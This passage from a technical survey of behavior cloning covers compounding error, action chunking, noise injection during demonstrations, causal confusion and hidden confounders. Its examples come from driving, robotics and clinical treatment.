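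They also tested common methods on their hard stable system. As training went on, the policy trained by ordinary behavior cloning made smaller errors on held-out demonstrations but larger ones in closed loop. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and improved further when it carried out four or eight actions between observations. Random actions beat all the learned policies because the system settles by itself.

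Better data can help even if the system is unstable without the expert. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions, cloning error grows only about linearly with the horizon. A learner that knows the dynamics can also reject any policy that would make the system unstable, though the search for a policy may take too much computation. Interactive imitation, which trains on states the learner itself reaches, can help too. For a model of an unstable plasma, *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that this training reduces error growth from exponential to polynomial.

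### Action chunking

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two remedies that robot developers already use. The first, *action chunking*, means predicting several future actions at once and carrying out some of them before taking a new observation. In an open-loop stable system, this gives errors time to shrink before the policy can react badly to them.

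The bad copy from the example shows how this works. In the demonstrations the offset halves at every step, so suppose the copy plans as if this will continue. When it sees an offset $x$, it commits to the actions $0.15x$, $0.075x$, $0.0375x$ and so on. They all push the wrong way, but they fade quickly while the system keeps removing a tenth of the offset per step. A chunk of $\ell$ actions multiplies the offset by

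$$1.375 \cdot 0.9^{\ell} - 0.375 \cdot 0.5^{\ell}$$

| Actions per chunk | Offset after one chunk, starting from 1 mm | Offset after 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 mm | 108 mm |
| 2 | 1.02 mm | 2.6 mm |
| 3 | 0.96 mm | 0.23 mm |
| 8 | 0.59 mm | 0.002 mm |

Three actions per chunk are enough to turn growth into decay, although the copy is no better at predicting the expert than before.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. If the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the policy's distance from the expert's path is at most a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy. The planned actions must also come from a policy that would be stable in the system assumed in planning, as the halving plan is here. The guarantee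 applies only if the policy carries out each predicted chunk in full before using new observations.

Their experiments support this. In Tool Hang, a simulated robot task that requires precise insertion, they trained networks on 100 demonstrations from an expert that used only the current state. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions the network predicted mattered much less. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not open-loop stable, chunking made performance much worse.

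### Adding noise while the expert acts

For systems that are unstable without the expert, Zhang and colleagues add random noise while collecting the data. The system carries out the expert's chosen action plus the noise, but the log records the action without the noise. Because the noise pushes the system off course, the log contains the expert's corrections. In the problem with two candidate systems, noise would push the state in the hidden direction, and the expert's response would reveal which system it was.

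The idea is older than this analysis. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) lists DART, a 2017 method that adds noise to the expert's actions, and later methods that disturb existing demonstrations and generate the corrections artificially. ALVINN's shifted camera images served a similar purpose.

When noise is added to the expert's actions during demonstrations, the log has to record the intended action, since otherwise the policy learns the noise. In HalfCheetah, where actions range from −1 to 1, the researchers added noise of about 0.4 to each component. Training on the noisy actions failed badly, while training on the intended ones improved performance. Some demonstrations should also be free of noise, because noise shifts the typical path in a nonlinear system, and a policy trained only on noisy runs may never learn the noise-free path precisely.

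With half the demonstrations disturbed, the bound on the squared distance from the expert's path is proportional to

$$\frac{H}{\sigma^2} \times \text{squared action error on the mixed data}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Growth is linear in the horizon instead of exponential, and more noise gives a better bound, up to a limit set by how smooth the system and the expert are. The noise doesn't have to reach every possible state. A policy's errors enter the system through its actions, as the noise does, so the noise pushes the state furthest in the directions where action errors would grow most.

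In HalfCheetah, noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger, even though the researchers collected them all before training. In a simulated humanoid, demonstrations with plain noise were more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies performed poorly and so visited less useful states.

### Does chunking work by limiting compounding error?

Apart from any effect on stability, chunking could also help a policy reproduce pauses. A person teaching a robot to insert a part may pause for ten steps to line it up. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames cannot tell how long it has been waiting, so it may wait far too long. If it commits to all ten steps at once, it can pause for the right length of time and move on.

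In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations. They trained policies to predict 15 actions from two frames, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before the policy made a new prediction from new frames. In their main task, a simulated robot arm screws a leg into a table top. When the demonstrations came from a scripted expert that used only information available to the policy, making a new prediction after every action worked best. When the researchers added pauses and repeated alignment moves to the script, carrying out several actions per prediction worked best, as it did with human demonstrations. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between human experts and experts without memory.

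The researchers then reduced compounding error in other ways, which should have made chunking much less useful if it helped mainly by limiting this error. With only 100 demonstrations from the expert without memory, chunks of four actions worked best, so compounding error did matter there. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best chunk length only slightly. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, each with 40 corrections, also changed it slightly for this expert, but not noticeably for the expert that paused. The researchers conclude that compounding error is real but that the expert's memory mattered more. They tested these interventions only on the table-leg task.

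Giving the policy more memory reduced the need for chunks. In one task, a real robot had to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle. With a memory of two frames, it did best with chunks of eight actions and succeeded in 75% of trials. With eight frames, it did best with chunks of two and succeeded in 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gain in success rate is uncertain, but the best chunk length also became shorter with more memory in the simulated tasks.

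Pauses cannot easily explain the Tool Hang result, because that expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small number of demonstrations made compounding error unusually important. Their result with 100 demonstrations supports this. They also suggest that the Tool Hang expert failed about 30% of its attempts, and that keeping only the successes can make the data look as if the expert had a memory.

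In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether chunking helps because it reduces the number of decisions. They used *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Across 90 simulated tasks, the best delayed policy succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 89% for the best chunked policy and 69% for one that acted on the latest observation. The benefit of chunking therefore doesn't have to come from making fewer decisions. The researchers argue that older observations help because fewer errors had built up when they were recorded, and they prove the same limit on error growth for delayed and chunked policies.

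On Tool Hang, however, delay achieved only 52% success, compared with 75% for chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of chunking's remaining advantage to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier moments. Choosing the delay at random at every step, which uses all of those predictions, raised success to 72%.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether robot tasks are stable enough for the theory to apply. In 12 simulated tasks, Goyal disturbed one action by about the size of a trained policy's typical error, replayed the following actions unchanged, and tracked the deviation for 24 steps. The deviation clearly shrank, at a rate that would at least halve it over 24 steps, in at most about 6% of states. It clearly grew, at a rate that would at least double it, in 3% to 31% of states,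 depending on the task and how the states were collected. In the rest, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. Letting the policy observe the state again after every step rarely made the deviation shrink. The deviation grew mostly in the first few steps and then leveled off. A large $C$ would allow the early growth, but stability also requires the deviation to shrink afterward. Chunking may still work well in these tasks, but it is doubtful that the stability guarantee explains why.

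### Cars, patients and surgical robots

Engineers know the equations of a car's motion well, so they can check whether a steering policy would make the car weave more and more widely. This check covers only the car itself, because other drivers' reactions are much harder to model.

Steering a car is not open-loop stable, because a car that points half a degree to the left keeps drifting if nobody corrects it. Developers can change this by having the policy choose a short path and a low-level controller steer the car along it. Zhang and colleagues point out that such controllers make a robot respond stably to position commands. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) treats the strength of the controller's corrections as a factor in how cloning errors grow. Chunking also delays the policy's reactions. At ten decisions per second and 20 meters per second, a car that carries out eight actions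 between observations travels 16 meters without reacting to anything new.

Disturbing the expert is easy in a driving simulator, where the worst outcome is a simulated crash. Developers can also alter recorded drives, as Waymo did with synthetic perturbations in its ChauffeurNet system.

No comparable equations exist for a critically ill child. Physiology differs between patients and changes with the illness, so developers cannot reliably rule out policies that would make a patient unstable. The problem of the two candidate systems is therefore a realistic worry in medicine. Two patients may look alike in records of usual care but respond in opposite ways to an unusual dose.

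Both remedies are hard to use at the bedside. The ECMO records have one state per hour, so a policy that chose actions in chunks of eight would go eight hours without looking at the patient. Adding noise would mean randomly raising or lowering the blood flow a clinician had chosen, to record how the clinician corrects it. Small changes within a range that clinicians consider equally good might be acceptable, but halving the noise makes the bound four times weaker. Existing records contain some variation because clinicians differ, but nobody chose that variation to cover the directions in which a policy's errors would grow.

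Surgical robots combine features of both settings. Low-level controllers can make the arm follow position commands stably, but the tissue it pulls on is much harder to predict. Developers can disturb a surgeon's commands and record the surgeon's corrections on a plastic model or dead animal tissue, but those corrections may not suit a living patient, whose tissue bleeds and moves with each breath.

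## How does a policy learn the wrong cue?

A cloned policy can also fail because it relies on the wrong input. Many things in a recorded drive correlate with the driver's action without causing it, and behavior cloning rewards a policy for using any of them. Researchers call this mistake *causal confusion*.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two policies learn from the same drives. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the policy that cannot see the dashboard drives well.

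Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second. The light is on in every braking frame except the first, so the rule "brake when the light is on" is right in 29 of the 30 frames. On the road, however, a policy that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only if the policy brakes.

The researchers tested this in five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the input, which in the games meant drawing a number on the screen. All policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but the policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never reached it. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions of the expert's actions but lowered the score in the game.

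Wang and colleagues (2019) compared driving policies with and without access to the car's past positions in a realistic video game. The policy with access predicted held-out actions better. But when it drove, it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 versus 1.3) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), though the results varied a lot.

### Finding the true causes

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train a single network while hiding a random subset of its inputs at each step, so that it can act on any subset. Each subset is a guess about which inputs caused the expert's actions. They then search for the right subset, either by running the policy with different subsets and comparing total rewards, or by asking the expert about states where the policy's actions differ most between subsets. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, so they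 assume that each input adds separately to a subset's score and estimate its contribution by linear regression.

In the two simplest tasks, the method identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. Querying the expert also worked in those tasks and required far fewer answers than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands for the hopping robot. In the Atari games, only the trial runs helped.

Trial runs require a setting where failure is safe and a way to measure success. The method also needs each input to represent one thing. The pixels of an image don't do this, so for the games, the researchers first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. They tested the method only on cues they had planted themselves.

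### The inertia problem

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a wrong cue that occurs naturally in driving data, the car's own speed. Their policy received a camera image, a route command and the car's speed. In the data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at ten frames a second, the rule "stay stopped if the speed is zero" is wrong in only one of about 300 frames, the one where the driver pulls away. A policy that follows this rule stops at its first red light and never moves again, a failure called the *inertia problem*.

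To measure such failures, the researchers built a benchmark called NoCrash in the CARLA driving simulator. It has 25 routes, each with no traffic, regular traffic or dense traffic. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a significant collision. The demonstrations came from a program that could read the position of every car and pedestrian, and all of them took place in one town, in four kinds of weather. The tests added a second town and two new kinds of weather. With ten hours of demonstrations, the best policy succeeded this often:

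| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and new weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The researchers then compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours. In most scenarios, 10 hours gave the best results. On empty roads in the new town and new weather, going from 10 to 100 hours cut the success rate from 91% to 55% and raised the share of drives that timed out from 4% to 42%. In the training town and weather, the success rate barely changed. The extra hours contained many more stops but little new variety, and the share of drives that failed because the car sat still grew with the amount of data.

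The decline had exceptions. In the new town with familiar weather, success on empty roads rose from 66% to 72%. Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. Without pre-training on ordinary photographs, more data mostly improved success, although inertia failures still became more common.

They partly fixed this by making the network also predict the car's speed from the image. The image-processing layers then had to detect visual signs of speed, such as free road ahead or the color of a traffic light, which made the policy less dependent on the speed input. This raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads in the new town and weather, but made almost no difference in regular traffic there.

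### The copycat problem

Removing the speed input does not solve the problem if the policy sees several frames, because changes between frames reveal how the car has been moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a *copycat* policy that works out its last action from past frames and repeats it. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect policies to do this when the expert's actions change slowly and can be worked out from the history.

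One test used a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the hopping robot, the prediction error for the clone was about one-eighth of that for the expert. The most predictable clones also tended to earn the lowest rewards relative to the expert. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating its previous movement instead of bending.

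In most of these tasks, a clone given two frames still scored higher than one given a single frame, because a single frame does not show speed. A good remedy therefore has to remove the shortcut but keep the information about motion.

### What the remedies give up

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, compared several remedies on the NoCrash benchmark. They built on the 2019 network, although better driving methods existed, and did not give any policy the car's speed. The results below are for dense traffic in the same town and weather conditions used for training.

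| Training method | Successful drives out of 100 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame and six earlier ones, no remedy | 34 | – |
| Current frame only | 13 | All information about motion |
| Random removal of past frames in training | 36 | Part of the history |
| Adversarial removal of the past action | 31 | Accuracy on the demonstrations |
| Extra weight on moments when the action changes | 42 | Weight on steady driving |
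| Predicting the change in action | 52 | Details of the scene, which the current frame must supply |
| DAgger with 150,000 expert answers | 43 | The expert's time, and training from demonstrations alone |

The adversarial method, from Wen and colleagues, trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that make this difficult. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy isn't pushed to discard what the two actions have in common. For the hopping robot, this method alone increased the policy's squared error in predicting the expert's actions about tenfold but more than doubled its reward, so an open-loop test would have favored the policy that earned less reward. The method helped little when the input was images, as the driving result confirms.

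Chuang and colleagues split the policy in two. One part sees the whole history and learns to predict only the change in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. During steady driving this change is close to zero whatever the last action was, so copying that action does not help, and this part has to notice events such as a traffic light turning green. The other part chooses the action from the resulting features and the current frame. A policy that used only the features failed every drive.

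The researchers also tested whether the policies still relied on the shortcut. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy intended to keep going, and replaced all past frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The policy without a remedy chose to stop in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for the researchers' policy.

### Where the problem stands in 2025 and 2026

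In recent driving systems, the shortcut is usually the car's own recent motion, or *ego status*. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes how a planner without cameras scored competitively on nuScenes, a benchmark that compares predicted paths with recorded ones. NAVSIM, a later benchmark, excludes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, and uses a short simulation instead of comparing paths. Its designers found that planners using only ego status were no longer competitive with those that used sensors.

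Better tests reward the shortcut less but do not stop policies from learning it. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes processing the scene separately from the car's motion so that the planner cannot bypass the scene. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several other designs but still calls causal confusion a persistent challenge. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) also describes the problem as unsolved.

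*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines a driving model that writes out its reasoning. On 120 clips, removing the history of the car's motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. On another 120 clips with unusual events, such as road works and crowds of pedestrians, it changed the plan about 12 times as much. Part of this difference is justified, because no planner can predict a car's position a few seconds ahead without knowing its speed. But in scenes with so many reasons to slow down, the camera images should matter more than they did.

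Evidence from robots is more mixed. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that older policies trained by regression copy their past actions too much. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault. Their actions were 10 to 100 times less predictable from the previous action than the expert's were. Adding history still lowered their success, so a policy that gets worse with more history is not necessarily copying its past actions.

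Agarwal, Wei and colleagues found in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) that long histories do less harm than earlier work suggested. More data and a better network design removed much of the drop in performance. They suspect that policies with long histories overfit small datasets, and they note that nobody has rigorously established how much causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

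### Is the problem really about causes?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that causal confusion is just covariate shift made worse by feedback. For example, if a policy brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it braked, so it brakes again.

Their main argument is that the record hides nothing in these examples. The brake light, the pedestrian and the previous action are all in the data. In the first frame of every stop, the pedestrian is visible and the light is off, yet the driver brakes. A policy that looks for pedestrians gets this frame right and one that follows the light gets it wrong. With unlimited data that covers every situation, and a policy class that contains the expert, cloning would therefore find the right rule. Spencer and colleagues blame limited data or a limited policy class instead, and distinguish three regimes:

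- **Easy:** The policy class contains the expert, so enough data brings the error rate $\varepsilon$ to zero. Plain cloning is sufficient.
- **Goldilocks:** The class does not contain the expert, but the expert sometimes visits every state the learner will reach. The learner is at most $C$ times as likely as the expert to be in any given state.
- **Hard:** The class does not contain the expert, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits. In the worst case, only an expert who answers new questions can prevent errors from growing with $H^2$.

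In the Goldilocks regime, the extra cost of cloning is at most

$$\min\left(C\mu H\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon H^2\right)$$

where $\mu$ is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. For the one-minute drive with $H = 600$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\mu = 10$, a $C$ of 10 gives at most 6 bad steps instead of 36. Spencer and colleagues show how to remove the factor $C$ with a simulator and no further answers from the expert. They run the policy to see which states it reaches, give more weight to demonstrations from those states, and train again.

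They also found that most standard benchmarks fall in the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning came close to the expert on most of seven control tasks. They repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including some by de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different policy classes.

Both sides expect the policy to depend on the cue, so changing the cue and watching the policy react, as in the test with frozen frames, cannot settle the dispute. It is more informative to keep every input and add varied data in which the cue no longer predicts the right action. If the failure disappears, Spencer and colleagues are right about that case. If it persists however much data is added, and the policy class is rich enough, the record must be missing something that influenced the expert, and Spencer and colleagues accept that the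 causal explanation would then be correct. The NoCrash results do not refute their view, because the extra hours of data came from the same town and the same expert.

*DriveMLP* (2026) offers some support for their view. In a closed-loop driving benchmark, adding ego status lowered one cloned planner's score from 61 to 55. The same input raised the score of a planner trained by reinforcement learning in simulation from 79 to 90, so the input was not harmful in itself. However, reinforcement learning changes both the objective and the states seen in training, and this comparison does not separate their effects.

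### When the input is part of the answer

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small network to correct it. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over. The small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model had output, and adds this correction to the large model's actions in later runs.

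If the small network is shown the large model's intended action, it can learn to cancel that action out. Suppose that in a certain position the operator always moves the gripper 2 mm to the right. If the large model intended 5 mm, the correction is −3 mm, and if it intended 8 mm, the correction is −6 mm. The rule "2 minus the intended action" fits both cases exactly, and adding the correction to the intended action always gives 2 mm.

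Guo and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the small network can compute any function of its inputs, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. Copying the intended action with its sign reversed is part of an exact solution, so no amount of data removes the copying. They instead withhold the intended action and give the network only the size of the intended step. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Corrections raised this to 95%, but success fell to 40% when the small network also saw the intended action. The number of trials was small.

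The theorem does not imply that the harm is permanent. Cloning the operator from scratch would also work with enough corrections and a large enough network. The robot fails because a small network has to learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. This fits Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on limited data and limited policies.

### Traces of decisions in a patient's chart

Clinicians' decisions leave similar cues in medical records. Suppose a doctor suspects a bloodstream infection, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics ten minutes later. A policy cloned from such records can learn to recommend antibiotics whenever it sees a blood culture order. It would score well on past charts but would not help a patient whose infection nobody has suspected yet. A treatment policy could also become a copycat if clinicians leave a machine's settings alone in most hours, because repeating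 the last setting would usually match what they did.

Developers cannot do trial runs on patients, but expert queries are more practical here than with DAgger. Developers can remove the culture order from a real chart and ask clinicians what they would do, without having to predict how a patient would respond to the policy's treatment. But removing such orders from the training data can lose useful information. The doctor may have ordered the culture because the patient looked ill, and the order may be the only sign of that in the record.

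## What if the expert knew something the record leaves out?

A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded factor that influences both the expert's action and what happens next. It differs from a misleading cue such as a brake light, which is in the data, so enough varied examples can expose it. For example, a clinician might give a drug because a patient looks pale, or because a relative says she was confused that morning. A driver might drive on after making eye contact with a pedestrian. The chart and the driving log contain these actions but not the reasons for them.

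### Two patients with the same chart

In this invented example, a group of patients look identical in the record, but half are severe cases and half are mild. A drug raises survival in severe cases from 40% to 80% and lowers it in mild cases from 95% to 70%. The clinician can tell them apart at the bedside and treats only the severe cases.

| Policy | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
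| Clinician who can tell them apart | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Treat everyone | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Perfect copy of the recorded frequencies | 60% | 82.5% | 71.25% |
| Treat no one | 40% | 95% | 67.5% |

In the record, half of these patients received the drug. The policy that maximizes the cloning objective therefore gives it with probability 0.5, so it treats half of the severe cases and half of the mild ones, which is worse than treating everyone. More charts would only make the 50% estimate more precise. Asking the clinician for more answers would not help either, because severity would still be missing from the policy's inputs.

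The copy and the clinician produce the same frequencies of recorded states and actions, so a test that compares only those cannot distinguish them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the imitator's goal as performing at least as well as the expert, and here the copy fails to do so despite matching the recorded behavior perfectly. The recorded outcomes are also misleading, because 80% of treated patients survived compared with 95% of untreated patients. This makes the drug look harmful, even though treating everyone would save more patients than treating no one. Off-policy evaluation can have the same bias.

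### When a missing factor is harmless

Suppose instead that the clinicians could not tell severe cases from mild ones. One clinician always gives the drug, the other never does, and the duty roster decides who sees which patient. The chart omits these habits too, but the copy now does as well as the clinicians, because their own patients survive at the same 71.25% rate. The habits affect survival only through the treatment, whereas severity also affects it directly.

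*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact test based on this difference. The test starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each factor, recorded or not, to whatever it directly influences.

1. Delete the arrows that leave the action.
2. Look for a set of inputs, among those the policy will see, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome.
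3. If there is such a set, clone the expert using only those inputs.

Using a variable on a path as an input blocks the path, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case, the path is already blocked, and using the variable as an input opens it.

The main example uses drone recordings of a highway. The drone films from above, so it records the positions and speeds of the cars ($Z$) but not the tail light of the car in front ($L$). The driver uses both to choose an acceleration ($A$), and $Y$ is how well the drive goes.

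| Graph | Arrows | Path left after step 1 | Can a policy that sees only $Z$ match the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail light matters for the outcome | $Z \to L$, $Z \to A$, $L \to A$, $Z \to Y$, $A \to Y$, $L \to Y$ | $A \leftarrow L \to Y$, which $Z$ cannot block | No |
| Tail light matters only to the driver | The same without $L \to Y$ | Only paths through $Z$, which $Z$ blocks | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues prove that the test is complete. If a blocking set exists, the clone's outcomes follow the same distribution as the expert's in every system that fits the graph. Without one, no method can guarantee this for every such system using only the graph and the demonstrations. In one system that fits the first graph, the driver always scores 1, while a perfect copy scores 0.5 on average.

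Imitation can still be possible after a failed test, because the actual frequencies in the data may rule out the bad cases. Suppose the log contains an intermediate result, and the action and the hidden factors affect the outcome only through it. A learner can then look for a policy that produces this intermediate result as often as the expert did, provided it can work out from the data how actions change the intermediate result. Whether it can do so again depends on the graph.

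The rule about meeting arrows implies that an extra input can do harm. In a synthetic model of the highway, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car on the left as an input. That braking responds to the tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the outcome, but it is unrelated to the driver's choices. A clone that uses the added input acts differently in bad weather, although the driver didn't. The distance between the clone's distribution of outcomes and the driver's was 0.29 with this input and 0.002 without it.

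The original test covers a single decision. Later work extended it to sequences of decisions, and *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) made it practical for tasks of a thousand steps or more by checking only a short window around each decision. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a four-legged robot walks through a maze in unrecorded wind. The wind disturbs the robot's compass, so a policy has to ignore the compass. Methods that used every input almost never reached the goal.

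Errors still compounded even with the right inputs. Cloning with the selected inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71% in a large one and 31% in an even longer task with a humanoid robot. Two new methods that added practice in the simulator averaged about 90% across all tasks.

### When the mix of patients changes

Making the missing factor visible later may not solve the problem. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where the expert saw the factor and the old data omits it, but the policy will see it when it acts. A hospital would be in this position if it introduced a blood test that separates severe from mild cases after years of charts without one.

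Suppose 70% of the patients in the old charts received the drug. Perhaps 70% were severe and the clinicians treated the severe ones, but the charts would look the same if 30% were severe and the clinicians treated the mild ones. A person would dismiss the second explanation, but an imitation learner has no measure of success to rule it out. If it picks that explanation, it will treat the mild patients and leave the severe ones untreated. With the survival rates above and equal numbers of severe and mild patients, 55% would survive, the lowest rate any policy could produce.

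If the learner knew that 70% of the old patients were severe, it could reject the second reading. But it can't infer that figure from today's patients if the mix may have changed by an unknown amount, so today's patients no longer help it interpret the old charts. Even without any change, a 50–50 mix would leave both readings open.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that the hidden factor does not affect how one state leads to the next, that it has at least as many possible values as there are actions, and that its distribution in the recorded data is unknown. Then two expert policies can produce identical data, even though one may be the best possible and the other the worst. In such a case, the demonstrations are useless for imitation without more information.

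At the opposite extreme, the unrecorded factor affects how states follow one another but not what counts as success. Any policy that matches the expert's frequencies of states and actions is then optimal, as long as every value of the factor met in deployment was also present when the expert data was collected. In a test of this result, an agent crossed a small grid of rooms to reach a goal. The expert data omitted the layout of the walls, but the agent could see it. Changing how often each layout occurred made little difference. Most real problems lie between these extremes. For example, the severity of a patient's illness affects what counts as good treatment, but it also affects later measurements, which give the learner some evidence of how ill each patient was.

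The researchers also trained a policy on 100 expert runs in a simulated recommendation service, with user characteristics missing from the data. The policy performed worse the more the mix of users in those runs differed from the mix it later served. When the two mixes were mirror images, the policy became one of the worst possible, even though it still did well on its imitation objective.

A learner can overcome this limit if it also receives a reward signal. In simulated tasks where a robot feeds, bathes or dresses a disabled person, policies trained with a reward did better with the incomplete expert data than without it. Giving more weight to the demonstrations that fit the current mix of patients often helped further. But this is reinforcement learning, and the policy has to practice in its environment, which rules out using it with real patients.

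### Noise that the expert does not see

So far the expert has known more than the record shows. Sometimes a factor escapes both. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, combine the two cases by writing the recorded action as

$$a_t = \pi^*(s_t, u_t) + n_t$$

Here $u_t$ is what the expert sees but the record omits, such as a pedestrian's glance. The noise $n_t$ affects both the recorded state and the action, and neither the expert nor the learner observes it.

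Wind is an example, again with invented numbers. A driver steers back by half a degree for every 10 centimeters that the car is off center. A gust that pushes the car 10 centimeters to the right also turns the steering wheel 2 degrees to the right before the driver can react. The car's offset is the sum of an old part, already there a few seconds ago, and a new part from the latest gust. The two are independent, and the old part has three times the variance of the new one. A clone that fits steering to offset by least squares then learns a slope of

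$$-0.5 + 2 \cdot \frac{1}{3+1} = 0$$

It does not correct the car's position at all, although the driver always does. More data does not change this slope.

The remedy is to use only the part of the offset that was predictable before the gust. The gust is unrelated to this part, so when this part is 10 centimeters larger, the wheel is on average half a degree further back, which is the driver's true rule. Statisticians call a variable used in this way an *instrument*. It must be unrelated to the noise, help predict the current state, and influence the action only through the information the policy is given.

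Shao and colleagues use earlier observations as the instrument. If $h_t$ is the recorded history up to step $t$, and noise from $k$ steps ago no longer matters, they look for a policy $\hat{\pi}$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \hat{\pi}(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0$$

The policy's errors must average to zero for any history ending $k$ steps earlier. The algorithm first trains a model to extend a history by $k$ steps, then fits the policy to these simulated continuations, which do not contain the actual noise.

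The history also provides hints about $u_t$, since a driver's recent behavior may show what the driver has noticed. The policy that results takes the average of what the expert would have intended, given those hints. Its shortfall is at most

$$H^2\left(c\,\nu\,\varepsilon + 2\delta\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error in fitting the condition above, $\nu$ is larger for weaker instruments, and $c$ depends on the noise. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. Better fitting can shrink $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$. In the example with two kinds of patients there is only one decision and no history, so this method can't improve on the copy.

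The tests used a model of airline ticket pricing and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. Plain cloning failed in all of them, and the new method did best. It needs a value for $k$, though, and the researchers measured what a wrong one costs. The true value was 10, and a reward of 1 means doing as well as an expert undisturbed by noise, while 0 means acting at random:

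| Value of $k$ given to the method | Reward, running robot | Reward, ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Too large a value is safer, because older observations are still unrelated to the noise, but they also say less about the present.

The data cannot show which value is right. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025), whose examples of hidden factors include a driver's fatigue and phone use, proposes statistical independence tests to select valid instruments. Shao and colleagues regard such tests as indirect checks that cannot prove an instrument valid. They also assume that the noise adds to the action, which is reasonable for wind. But they say their method does not suit every setting and single out healthcare, where hidden factors typically act in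 more complicated ways.

### Noisy measurements

A factor can also be recorded inaccurately. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) consider an expert who acts on current vital signs and on an underlying condition from the previous time step. The learner gets only a noisy measurement of that condition. In their hospital example, the condition is the blood lactate level, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen.

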